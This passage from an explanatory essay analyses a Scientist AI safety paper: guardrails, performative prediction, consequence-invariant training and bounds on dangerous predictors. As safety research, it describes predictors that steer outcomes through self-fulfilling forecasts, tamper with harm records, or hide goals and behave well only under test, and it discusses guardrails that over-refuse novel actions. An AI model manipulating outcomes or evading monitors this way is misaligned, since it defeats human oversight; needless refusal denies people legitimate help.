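| C | 1% | 60% |

The average risk is 0.78%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. With α = 0.05, only A and B count as plausible. The higher of their two risks is 1%, so the cautious rule also allows the action. With α = 0.005, C counts as plausible too, and the cautious rule blocks the action.

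The same rule offers some protection against hostile hypotheses. If the honest theory predicts harm and is still on the list, that is enough to block the action, even if the hostile theory is a million times more probable. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so the data cannot favour the theory about actual harm. With a small enough α, both stay on the list, and if the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can refuse the first act of tampering. This is some defence against the human simulator from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, as long as the plain reading has enough prior probability.

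The guarantee can lead to needless refusals. If the correct theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a 99% guarantee needs an α below about 10⁻³⁰³. The list will then include theories in which everything works as usual except that the proposed action kills someone. If nobody has tried the action, no record contradicts these theories, and the rule could make the system refuse nearly everything new. Bengio and colleagues call this overcaution an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence against such theories.

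The paper tests the rule in a small game. An agent chooses among ten options whose average rewards depend on which of 1,024 hidden patterns is in effect, and an episode ends in an "explosion" if a reward exceeds a threshold. The guardrail rarely intervened when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Each pattern starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so even a 90% guarantee requires an α below about 0.0001. For larger values of α, the estimate exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was mostly for less dangerous actions, and the estimate was usually too low when the true risk was 50%.

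A real system would also have to search for the most alarming plausible theory. Bengio points out in his essay that a network that has missed a plausible theory gives it a tiny probability, so it will hardly ever sample that theory and detect the mistake. Accidentally including an implausible theory is less serious, because it only makes the system more cautious.

The cautious rule cannot correct for a prior that leaves out the true theory. If heads were the harmful outcome in the example of the two wrong coins, the list after 100 tosses would contain only the 40% model unless α was below about one in 82,000. With any larger α, the rule would bound the risk at 40%, although the true risk is 55%. The 2026 design also does not use the rule. Its guardrail uses the predictor's own probability of harm, which approximates an average over theories, and relies on a conservatively chosen threshold.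 A theory like C, with a posterior of 1%, can raise that average by at most one percentage point.

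## Handling predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can be accurate and still affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 30% or higher, enough depositors withdraw their money to raise the chance to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would therefore both be correct, but publishing 90% makes a run 18 times as likely as publishing 5%.

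A predictor could exploit this without giving a false or miscalibrated answer. Suppose it forecasts a 90% chance of a run for ten of 100 such banks and a 5% chance for the rest. About nine of the ten will suffer runs, along with four or five of the others. These forecasts are calibrated overall and within every group of banks, so even multicalibration would not reveal a problem, although the predictor has determined which banks are likely to fail.

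### Self-fulfilling fixed points

A prediction is performative if releasing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. The term "performative prediction" comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply the idea to probability forecasts. They write f(p) for the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced p. A forecast is a fixed point if

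f(p) = p,

so that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. In the bank example, 20% is not a fixed point, because announcing it produces a chance of 5%. The fixed points are 5% and 90%.

At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, but there may be none if f jumps. Suppose that forecasting a 30% or higher chance of a run prompts the central bank to rescue the bank, which lowers the chance to 5%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 90%. Then every forecast is wrong, much as in Oakes's example, where the weather is chosen to make any fixed prior's forecasts fail.

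### What an ordinary scoring rule rewards

Most work on proper scoring rules assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes.

If training counts a forecast's influence on the outcome, the score also rewards making the outcome easier to predict. A correct forecast of p has an average squared-error penalty of p(1 − p). Suppose a bank run is 5% likely after a 5% forecast and 90% likely after a 90% forecast. The penalties are 0.0475 and 0.09, so training that selects for the lowest penalty will favour the 5% forecast. But if high forecasts made a run 99% likely, a correct 99% forecast would have a penalty of only 0.0099, and the same training would favour causing the run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any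 strictly proper rule, a fixed point (a forecast that is correct once its own influence is counted) never has the best score if it lies between two others. Their bank example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so no such rule makes 60% the best answer.

The best-scoring forecast may not be a fixed point. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% plus half the forecast. The only fixed point is 60%, with an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100% produces a chance of 80%, so the penalty is 0 four times out of five and 1 otherwise, or 0.20 on average. The falsely certain forecast therefore scores better than the honest forecast of 60%. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, if a smooth f is drawn at random from a broad enough family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

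They also show that, under the squared-error score, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. The strength is the number of points the true chance moves for each point the forecast moves. With a strength of 0.1, a forecast of 99% can be best-scoring when the true chance is 94%, so the forecaster would be wrong about six times as often as stated. In 948 randomly generated situations with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

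A different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if there are only two outcomes and the prediction's influence has a known maximum strength. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with this guarantee, the penalty for a small misreport varies exponentially across predictions. With a strength of 0.5 and a permitted error of one point, the type of rule they construct penalizes a small misreport near 67% about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near 50%. They warn that a model trained on such a rule may predict badly where the penalties are small. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the influence when the influence is weak.

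An earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), adds audits to the two-outcome case. It shows that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in this model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it. But in the bank example, a rule that only enforces accuracy gives no basis for choosing between 5% and 90%, since both forecasts are accurate.

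### Separating the answer from the choice

The 2026 paper takes this choice away from the predictor. Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an intervention, which means an action that someone sets from outside. Instead of asking whether there will be a run, the surrounding program asks how likely a run would be if the system released a particular number:

| Answer released | Chance of a run | Fixed point? |
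|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | No |
| 50% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

A reader who sees a published forecast of 90% might infer that the bank was already weak. Setting the answer to 90% gives no evidence of that, so it should change only the predictor's estimates of later events.

Each row has a single posterior probability, so the predictor has nothing to choose. The outer program then looks for values of q that satisfy

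q = Q(run | the system releases q).

The program finds that 5% and 90% both satisfy the equation, and it picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of a named harm. If no value satisfies the equation, the program can release one that comes close to satisfying it.

In a March 2026 overview, LawZero suggested choosing among fixed points without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the prediction that commits least about the future. In the bank example, that prediction is 90%, because it is closer to 50% than the alternative, so this rule would bring about the run. Choosing the safer fixed point avoids the run. It also gives the system as a whole a goal, though one that its designers have written down.

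The main benefit of this arrangement is that a predictor can no longer influence the outcome by choosing between correct answers. To bring about a run, it would have to give wrong answers, such as that any forecast below 30% leads to a run with probability 60%. The program would then find only one fixed point, 90%, and release it. These wrong answers differ from the posterior, so the training objective should penalise them. But the outcome would not show that they were wrong, because the program would have released 90% and nobody would see the effect of a lower forecast.

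The design therefore depends on accurate answers to hypothetical questions, and LawZero calls getting them an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. A predictor might learn from these that forecasts can influence outcomes, but it won't learn how a particular bank's depositors would react.

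Withholding the forecast isn't always safe either. A newspaper that published forecasts for every bank except one could start a run on that bank. The paper assumes that silence is the conservative option and leaves exceptions to a separate analysis.

### Consequence-invariant training

Asking hypothetical questions would achieve little if training still rewarded predictors for the effects of their answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore ban any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor for the effects of its released answers. The ban covers both predicted and observed effects, and it also applies to choosing among saved versions of the network. For example, training may penalise a predictor for misjudging the chance of a bank run, but not for causing one.

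This goes further than the related assumption in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) that the predictor is "myopic". A myopic predictor makes each output the best possible prediction and doesn't use early outputs to make later predictions easier. A predictor that picks between 5% and 90% by its expected score on that one question could count as myopic, but it would still be choosing what happens to the bank.

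The formal version of consequence-invariance is a symmetry condition. Let σ be a relabelling that pairs each possible world with another one that has the same past, such that every event keeps its prior probability when relabelled. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin after the system's release, σ could exchange heads and tails. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

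Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

which means that it gives the same answer to a question and to its relabelled version. A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one predictor to another is always as likely as the step between their relabelled versions. Training that favoured predictors for bringing about heads would violate this, because exchanging heads and tails would reverse the preference.

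The posterior satisfies the condition because relabelling changes neither the data nor the prior probabilities. A predictor that always outputs 50% also satisfies it, so the condition doesn't imply accuracy. The condition also gives little direct protection in the bank example, because simply swapping "run" and "no run" is not a permitted relabelling when the prior gives them different probabilities.

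Bengio and colleagues concede the condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They suggest building it into the objective by separating two kinds of loss. One would train the system to fit explanations to past data, and the other would train it to predict future effects from those explanations, without letting prediction errors alter the explanations. They have not yet shown that this construction meets the formal condition.

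### A random walk that forecasts control

In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right along the whole numbers at each tick. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right from the marker's current position. Any released forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in this range is correct.

A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% when the marker is to the left of +10, 25% when it is to the right and 50% when it is at +10. In the long run, the marker would be within two steps of +10 about 93% of the time. A predictor that always forecast 50% would be just as accurate, but after 10,000 steps the marker would typically be about 100 steps from its starting point.

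The relevant relabelling is a mirror that exchanges left and right, in both the moves and the forecasts. The forecasts of a consequence-invariant predictor at positions z and −z must therefore add up to 100%:

| Position | Steering to +10 | Steering to 0 | Pushing away from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| +5 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Does the symmetry allow it? | No | Yes | Yes |

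Steering to +10 fails because its forecasts at −5 and +5 add up to 150%. Steering to 0 passes because the mirror leaves 0 in place, an exception that Bengio and colleagues point out. Pushing away from 0 also passes. If harm meant straying 100 steps in either direction, a predictor of this kind would cause it after about 200 steps, whereas an unsteered marker would take about 10,000. The protection depends on how many permitted relabellings turn the harmful outcome into a different one. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

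The predictor in the example satisfies the symmetry, but the paper requires only that training satisfy it, because a randomly initialised network almost certainly won't. Symmetric training from a symmetric starting distribution can still produce a predictor that steers to +10, as long as it is equally likely to produce one that steers to −10. With a single mirror, the chance of steering to +10 can therefore be as high as one half. If relabellings exchanged 1,000 such targets, the chance would be at most one in 1,000.

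Training can even reward influence without breaking the mirror symmetry. A correct forecast of 25% or 75% has an average penalty of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for 50%, so selecting predictors for a low penalty after deployment would push forecasts toward 25% and 75%. Because this selection would treat every predictor and its mirror image alike, the symmetry does not exclude the incentive that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, but the explicit ban on signals from consequences does. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the ban and the symmetry condition to future work.

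### Retraining and choosing between predictors

The 2026 paper lets developers add later outcomes, as ordinary records, to the data for a new round of training. Whether this restores the excluded signal depends on how training uses those records. Suppose again that the chance of a run is 30% plus half the forecast, and that the first predictor forecasts 100%. Runs then follow 80% of the time, so a predictor retrained to match this frequency forecasts 80%. With further retraining, the frequency falls to 70%, then 65%, and approaches the fixed point at 60%. Retraining moves the forecast away from 100% even though 100% has the lowest penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this procedure always reaches the fixed point if the strength of the influence is below 1. Reinforcement learning that compared the penalties of different forecasts after their release would instead favour 100%.

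Retraining can still determine the outcome even when nobody chooses a forecast for its effects. In the bank example with three fixed points, retraining moves a first forecast of 50% to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually 10%. It moves a first forecast of 70% to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually 90%. The first forecast therefore determines whether the bank will probably survive.

Recording which forecast the system released would help, because the posterior could then reflect how the chance of a run depends on the forecast. But the records would cover only released forecasts, so if the system always releases 90%, they can't show what would have happened had it released 5%.

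Frequent retraining also makes it harder to distinguish a new run from a feedback loop, for example if a developer updates the same network every night on the previous day's outcomes. Bengio and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover training the predictor through its own interactions and feedback from their effects, and that such training brings back the selection pressure they want to exclude.

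Choosing between finished predictors by their track records can reward influence on outcomes, even if no training step did. Suppose a developer tests two predictors where the chance of a run is 30% plus half the forecast. One forecasts 60% and has an average penalty of 0.24, while the other forecasts 100% and has an average penalty of 0.20. If the developer keeps the second for its lower penalty, they have selected the predictor that raises the chance of a run more. The paper requires developers to choose between versions using only measures computed from the fixed dataset. But this rule applies to the training process, so customers may still choose between rival companies' predictors by their track records.

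Even a fixed dataset can favour the existing predictor. Suppose a newspaper published an earlier system's prediction that each bank in a group had a 90% chance of a run, and 90% of them suffered runs. A candidate that predicts 5% scores much worse on those records than one that predicts 90%, although 5% would have been correct if the newspaper had published it instead. Developers can avoid this by having both candidates predict the chance of a run given that the newspaper published 90%, since the correct answer is then 90% for both.

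The effect of such choices grows with repetition. If one predictor in a million steers toward some harm, picking the best of ten independently trained predictors raises the chance of getting one that does to at most ten in a million. If developers then make ten variants of the winner and choose again, this limit can rise tenfold with each round, reaching 100% after six rounds in total.

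## Bounding coordinated errors on safety-critical questions

Epistemic caution limits only the share of all answers that fail. If up to 0.1% of answers can fail and 0.05% of the questions are safety-critical, every safety-critical answer could fail within that limit.

More training would eventually close the gap, but developers couldn't tell when this had happened. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that questions about harm carry a minimum share of the weight in the training objective. If that share is 10%, the average loss on these questions is at most ten times the overall loss. This bound helps, but it applies only to the average over all questions about harm, and a particular disaster may depend on only a few of them.

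They therefore base their main argument instead on the proportion of possible predictors that make the errors a disaster would require, and on how likely training is to produce one of them.

### The guardrail rule

The designers first describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, for example that the system has copied its weights to an outside server. Before releasing an answer q, the surrounding program compares the predictor's estimates of H with and without the release by calculating

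Δ = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | abstain),

where logit p is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) and a negative difference counts as zero. The system withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose.

With α = 0.1, the guardrail blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.105 or more. It would block an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 1.2%, or from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, but would release one that raises it from 1% to 1.05%.

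If 100 answers each fall just short of the threshold and their effects on the log-odds of harm add up, they multiply the odds by about 22,000. A risk of one in a million then becomes about 2%. The paper therefore sets a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase in risk over the whole deployment.

### Dangerous predictors and loss bands

A predictor's residual risk a_H(Q) is the increase in the log-odds of H when the system answers questions behind its guardrail instead of always abstaining. The predictor is dangerous if this increase exceeds A_safe.

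The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates, whereas the definition of danger uses the posterior P_n. A predictor that underestimates the risk of explaining how to make a toxin may pass its own guardrail and still count as dangerous, because the risk is higher under P_n. But if P_n also underestimates the risk, the predictor doesn't count as dangerous, even if harm results. To avoid infinite log-odds, the definition also raises every probability below some minimum ε to ε, so an increase that stays below ε has no effect.

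To compare predictors before and after training, Bengio and colleagues group them by their training loss J, which is zero only for the posterior. They divide the range of losses into intervals of equal width, and the predictors whose losses fall in the same interval form a loss band.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band, at any step.

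### Theorem 5.26

The theorem is that at every training step t,

chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For the proof, write ν_t(B) for the chance that the predictor is in band B at step t, and ν_t(A | B) for the chance that it is dangerous if it is in that band. The total chance of a dangerous predictor is

Σ ν_t(A | B) · ν_t(B),

summed over all bands. By the definition of C_bad, ν_t(A | B) is at most C_bad times the dangerous share of the same band at initialisation, and that share is at most R_shell. Every term is therefore at most C_bad · R_shell · ν_t(B). The probabilities ν_t(B) add up to 1, which gives the bound.

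Suppose there are three bands and C_bad is 1,000:

| Loss band | Chance that the trained predictor is in it | Dangerous share at initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 1 in a billion |
| Middle | 25% | 4 in a billion |
| High | 5% | 2 in a billion |

R_shell is 4 in a billion, so the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 4 in a million. Using each band's own share instead of the largest share lowers the bound to 1.8 in a million.

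Training mainly moves predictors from high loss to low loss, and the bands allow for this. The bound depends only on what happens within each band, so it stays the same however drastic that move is. It also holds if training stops early. But the probability applies to training runs, not to individual answers. If the bound is 4 in a million, at most about four of a million independent runs should produce a dangerous predictor, and the theorem does not protect a developer whose run is one of them.

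### Safety in the limit

Appendix A of the paper gives a simpler result that needs neither factor. If the predictor converges to the posterior, its guarded deployment should converge to the posterior's guarded deployment, so

a_H(Q_t) → a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe.

The inequality is a premise, which the paper calls guardrail adequacy. It means that a system with a perfect copy of the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The rule for individual answers doesn't imply this, because 100 answers that each follow the rule can together multiply the odds by 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume guardrail adequacy for each harm and each way of deploying the system, and they suggest treating A_safe as a budget to divide among the answers.

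The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that an accurate system, if asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include building an AI agent to work on the problem. The predictor would have made no error, so neither convergence nor the rarity of dangerous predictors would help. Safety would depend on whether the guardrail detected that releasing the plan was risky.

The limit result also has a small technical gap. If the posterior's estimated increase in harm is exactly α for some answer, the ideal guardrail withholds it, but a guardrail using a predictor whose estimate approaches α from below keeps releasing it. A slightly lower threshold in the deployed system would avoid this. More importantly, no real system reaches the limit, and Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover these imperfect predictors.

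### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The case for a small R_shell starts from harms that take many steps. Bengio gave an example from Go in his 2025 talk. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He proposed measuring agency by the logarithm of such numbers, so a policy that reliably wins would score about 664 bits.

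The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users, each of whom the chatbot influences gradually over 100 critical turns. The guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

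0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also limit the argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover cases where one moderate misjudgment about a toxin is enough to cause a death.

Appendix B replaces independent errors with geometry. We can picture a predictor's errors on d questions as an arrow with d coordinates, one for each question. Predictors with similar loss have arrows of similar length, so they lie near the surface of a sphere centred on the posterior. Suppose m of the coordinates matter for the harm. A predictor's score v is the share of its squared error that falls on those coordinates, and the predictor is dangerous if the score is high enough. If every direction is equally likely, the average score is b = m/d. According to Lemma B.5, the share of predictors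 that score at least v, for any v above b, is at most

exp(−(d/2) · [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]).

Take 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 matter for the harm, and count a score of 0.1 as dangerous. The average score is 0.01. The expression in square brackets is about 0.1445, and multiplying by 500 gives 72.2, so the dangerous share is at most e⁻⁷²·², or about 4 × 10⁻³². The result is very sensitive to the numbers we choose:

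| Dimensions | Harm-relevant dimensions | Dangerous score | Bound on the dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 14% |

Real networks don't spread their errors evenly in all directions, so the appendix multiplies this share by three corrections, which account for the number of error patterns that could produce the harm, for random networks that produce some patterns more often than others, and for training that makes dangerous predictors more common within a band. If the corrections are 10¹⁰, 10³ and 10⁶, the bound in the first row rises to only 4 × 10⁻¹³.

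The training correction depends on what the optimiser can respond to, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss. Because training is consequence-invariant, none of these features directly identifies dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues conclude that training could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations. They expect the logarithm of the training correction to grow with m, not with the much larger d.

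### Testing the argument

Critics do not appear to have published anything on Theorem 5.26 yet, so the tests below come from working through the paper's definitions.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends far more on the assumption that errors are independent than on the 1% error rate. Neural networks generalise by using the same internal features for many questions, so their errors tend to occur together. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 has learned to treat any warmly worded reply as safe, and this flaw is enough to produce all the chatbot errors. The share of predictors that are dangerous is then at least 10⁻⁴, whether the harm requires 100 errors or 10,000.

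A single flaw in the predictor can defeat the guardrail. Suppose the predictor is accurate on ordinary questions but gives the same probability of harm whether or not the system releases its answer. The difference Δ is then zero for every answer, so the guardrail never blocks anything as long as α is above zero. If users ask for dangerous information, this predictor can be dangerous by the paper's definition without any complicated pattern of errors. This mistake is plausible because few training records describe what happened after the predictor's own answers. The paper requires training on questions about released answers, which should penalise the mistake, and developers could test for it with cases in which release obviously matters.

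For the same reason, a cautious starting point offers less protection than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting the network with answers near 50%, because a network overlooks a harm only if it gives that harm a low probability. But a network that answers 50% in both cases also has a Δ of zero, and it is harmless mainly because its answers are useless.

How rare dangerous predictors are also depends on whether the harm requires particular errors or only enough of them. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance of making 100 specified errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If any 100 errors out of 1,000 opportunities are enough, the chance is below 10⁻⁶⁰. But if any 100 out of 10,000 are enough, about half of all predictors are dangerous, because predictors make 100 errors on average. A harm that an attacker or an unlucky user could trigger in many ways may therefore require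 very little coordination between errors.

A larger space of questions doesn't necessarily make dangerous predictors rarer, either. Suppose causing a harm takes ten errors, each with a square ten times the average squared error. Among 1,000 questions, these errors make up 10% of the total squared error, as in the first row of the table. Among a million questions with the same average, they make up only 0.01%, so a score of 0.0001 is dangerous. Lemma B.5 then gives a bound of about 3.5 × 10⁻³¹, slightly weaker than for 1,000 questions, despite a thousand times as many dimensions.

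In this example, the rarity comes from the number and size of the errors that the harm requires. The paper's argument relies on the rarity term growing with d while the corrections grow only with m. If both grow with m, the corrections can cancel the rarity. For instance, if training made dangerous predictors 1,000 times as common for each of the ten harm-relevant dimensions, it would multiply their share by 10³⁰ and raise the bound to 35%.

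The choice of random networks as the baseline raises another concern. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours, before the paper appeared, that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. Random networks are harmless, but mostly because they are incompetent. The theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare among random networks in every loss band, including the bands that good predictors reach. A network that guessed at random would answer all 1,000 of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Nobody will ever see a random network in such a band, so experience with ordinary random networks is no evidence of how many networks in that band would be dangerous.

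The baseline also explains why Bengio said that developers would lose the guarantee if they fine-tuned an existing model. The starting distribution would then consist of versions of that model. If that model already tended to deceive, dangerous predictors could be common before the new training began.

C_bad is just as hard to determine. The theorem requires only that it be finite, which is a very weak condition. If there are finitely many bands and each contains some dangerous predictors at initialisation, a finite C_bad always exists, because training can't raise the dangerous share above 100%. For example, with an initial dangerous share of 10⁻³⁰ in every band, C_bad = 10³⁰ would meet the requirement even if every training run produced a dangerous predictor, but the bound would then be 1, which excludes nothing.

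A useful bound needs C_bad to be much smaller than 1/R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor is directly computable in practice. Training doesn't reward harm, which is a good reason to doubt that it would target dangerous predictors. This is a weaker reason to expect a particular limit on C_bad, because training also favours some kinds of network over others within a band. If training favours simple rules, and "treat warmly worded replies as safe" is one, then training may make that flaw much more common without any signal about its consequences.

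Adding random noise to training might help by spreading predictors more evenly within each band. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio listed noise among the properties of training that make the guarantee possible. The paper says only that noise may reduce the concentration of dangerous predictors and that its effect on C_bad still needs study.

### Hidden optimisers

Training searches for a network with a low loss, but the network it finds might itself search for outputs that serve some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) analyses this risk. Such a network could predict accurately on almost every question and give wrong answers only where they served its goal. It might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

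A hidden optimiser is the most serious case of a shared feature, because a single goal can coordinate any number of errors. A good predictor already needs some way to represent planning, since it has to forecast what people who plan will do. Nobody knows how many more bits of description a real network would need to use that representation in pursuit of a harmful goal, but suppose it takes 100, and each bit halves the share of networks that have the goal. The dangerous share is then about 10⁻³⁰, which is very small but far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and it doesn't fall further as the plan gets longer.

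Bengio and colleagues reply that their theorem applies whatever causes the errors. The harm requires a structured pattern of errors, and the theorem covers every predictor that produces this pattern, whether through a hidden optimiser or ordinary inaccuracy. They read the theorem correctly, but a hidden optimiser is a reason to doubt that the pattern is rare, so their reply doesn't settle the size of R_shell.

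They also argue that a hidden optimiser must reveal itself either through goals that appear in the system's explanations, where people can read them, or through answers that depart from the posterior, which the objective penalises. They describe the second case as coordinated behaviour with a high loss. But the loss can be low. If the critical questions carry a millionth of the training weight, an extra loss of 1 on each of them raises the average by only 0.000001. Requiring questions about harm to carry a minimum weight increases the loss from such errors, but the critical questions may still be a tiny part of that group.

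Another reply is that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which should make a long plan harder to carry out. This would hinder a plan that has to adapt to events, but a network could still follow a fixed rule, such as underestimating one kind of risk, because the same weights produce every answer. The surrounding program may also supply a history of earlier questions as context.

The strongest reply is that a hidden optimiser would gain nothing in training from its harmful answers. Reinforcement learning can reward a network for achieving things in the world, and a hidden optimiser is one way to earn that reward. Scientist AI's training only rewards agreement with a fixed target, and a network that matched the target exactly could not make strategic errors. A hidden optimiser could still arise if the machinery for pursuing goals also helped with prediction.

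### Trying to falsify the bound

Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could prove their argument wrong. Researchers would train many networks independently from different random weights and record their losses. They would then search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. For bands that random networks almost never reach, Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level.

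A high share of dangerous predictors among trained networks would show that the product of R_shell and C_bad isn't small, but not which of the two is large. R_shell describes networks before training, so a high share after training could equally come from a large C_bad. Researchers would also need a substitute for the definition of danger, because it uses a posterior that nobody can calculate.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If one trained predictor in 10,000 were dangerous, examining 1,000 of them would still turn up none about 90% of the time, even if every dangerous one examined were recognised. A search of that size could not distinguish that rate from 10⁻³². According to the paper, such tests can refute the claim but not certify it, which would take structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling.

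The paper also suggests checking whether features that training responds to, such as gradients and curvature, predict which networks in a band are dangerous. If they do, training could favour those networks by accident. Small tasks with a known posterior would be a good place to start, because researchers could calculate each network's residual risk for a toy harm. They could then increase the number of errors that the harm requires. The share of dangerous networks should fall exponentially if the errors are close to independent, but level off if a few shared features cause most of them.

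## Testing confident answers with a finite sample

A tester can estimate how often a predictor's confident answers are wrong by checking a sample of them against known facts. This requires no argument about limits, and it works for a predictor whose training has ended, for which the results of Bengio and colleagues give no error rate.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a tester draws n confident answers independently from those the predictor gives in use, and all of them turn out to be correct. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can therefore reject, at 95% confidence, any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. To reject every rate of 1% or more, n has to satisfy

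0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07,

so 299 correct answers are enough. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. A handy approximation is that n clean answers put the error rate below 3/n.

Medical researchers plan small safety trials this way. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, describe a cancer drug that causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with that treatment is below 31%.

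A predictor with an error rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. Testers can allow one error if they use a sample of 473 answers, or two errors if they use 628. They have to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed in advance, because someone who keeps adding questions until the result looks good will eventually pass predictors that should fail. Testing many predictors has a similar effect. If 20 predictors each have an error rate of 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes the 299-answer test.

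"95% confidence" also doesn't mean a predictor that passes has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose 90% of the predictors that developers submit have an error rate of 1%, and the other 10% have a rate of 0.5%. The worse ones pass 5% of the time and the better ones 22% of the time, so two thirds of those that pass still have the 1% rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends reporting how far a clean result shifts the odds between two such rates. Here, 299 clean answers shift the odds by a factor of about 4.5, and a factor of ten would take 458.

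Confirming a very low error rate takes a very large sample. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce the work when testers know roughly which kinds of question the predictor tends to get wrong. They draw more of those questions, then reweight the results. If a kind of question makes up 1% of deployment and 50% of the test, each error on it counts as a fiftieth of an error. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this method to language models on arithmetic word problems. Even there, a model with no failures in a million-question evaluation could still have an error rate of up to 5.3 in a million.

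### When the calculation fails

The figure of 299 assumes independent answers. Suppose the test contains 23 questions, each in 13 paraphrases, and the predictor always gets either all or none of a question's paraphrases right. The tester then has only 23 independent results, and a clean sheet shows no more than that the error rate is below 12%. For weaker dependence, Kaur divides the number of questions by the design effect,

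1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of each family of similar questions and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With m = 13 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.2, so 299 questions are worth about 136, and the limit rises from 1% to 2.2%. Kaur describes this as a first approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

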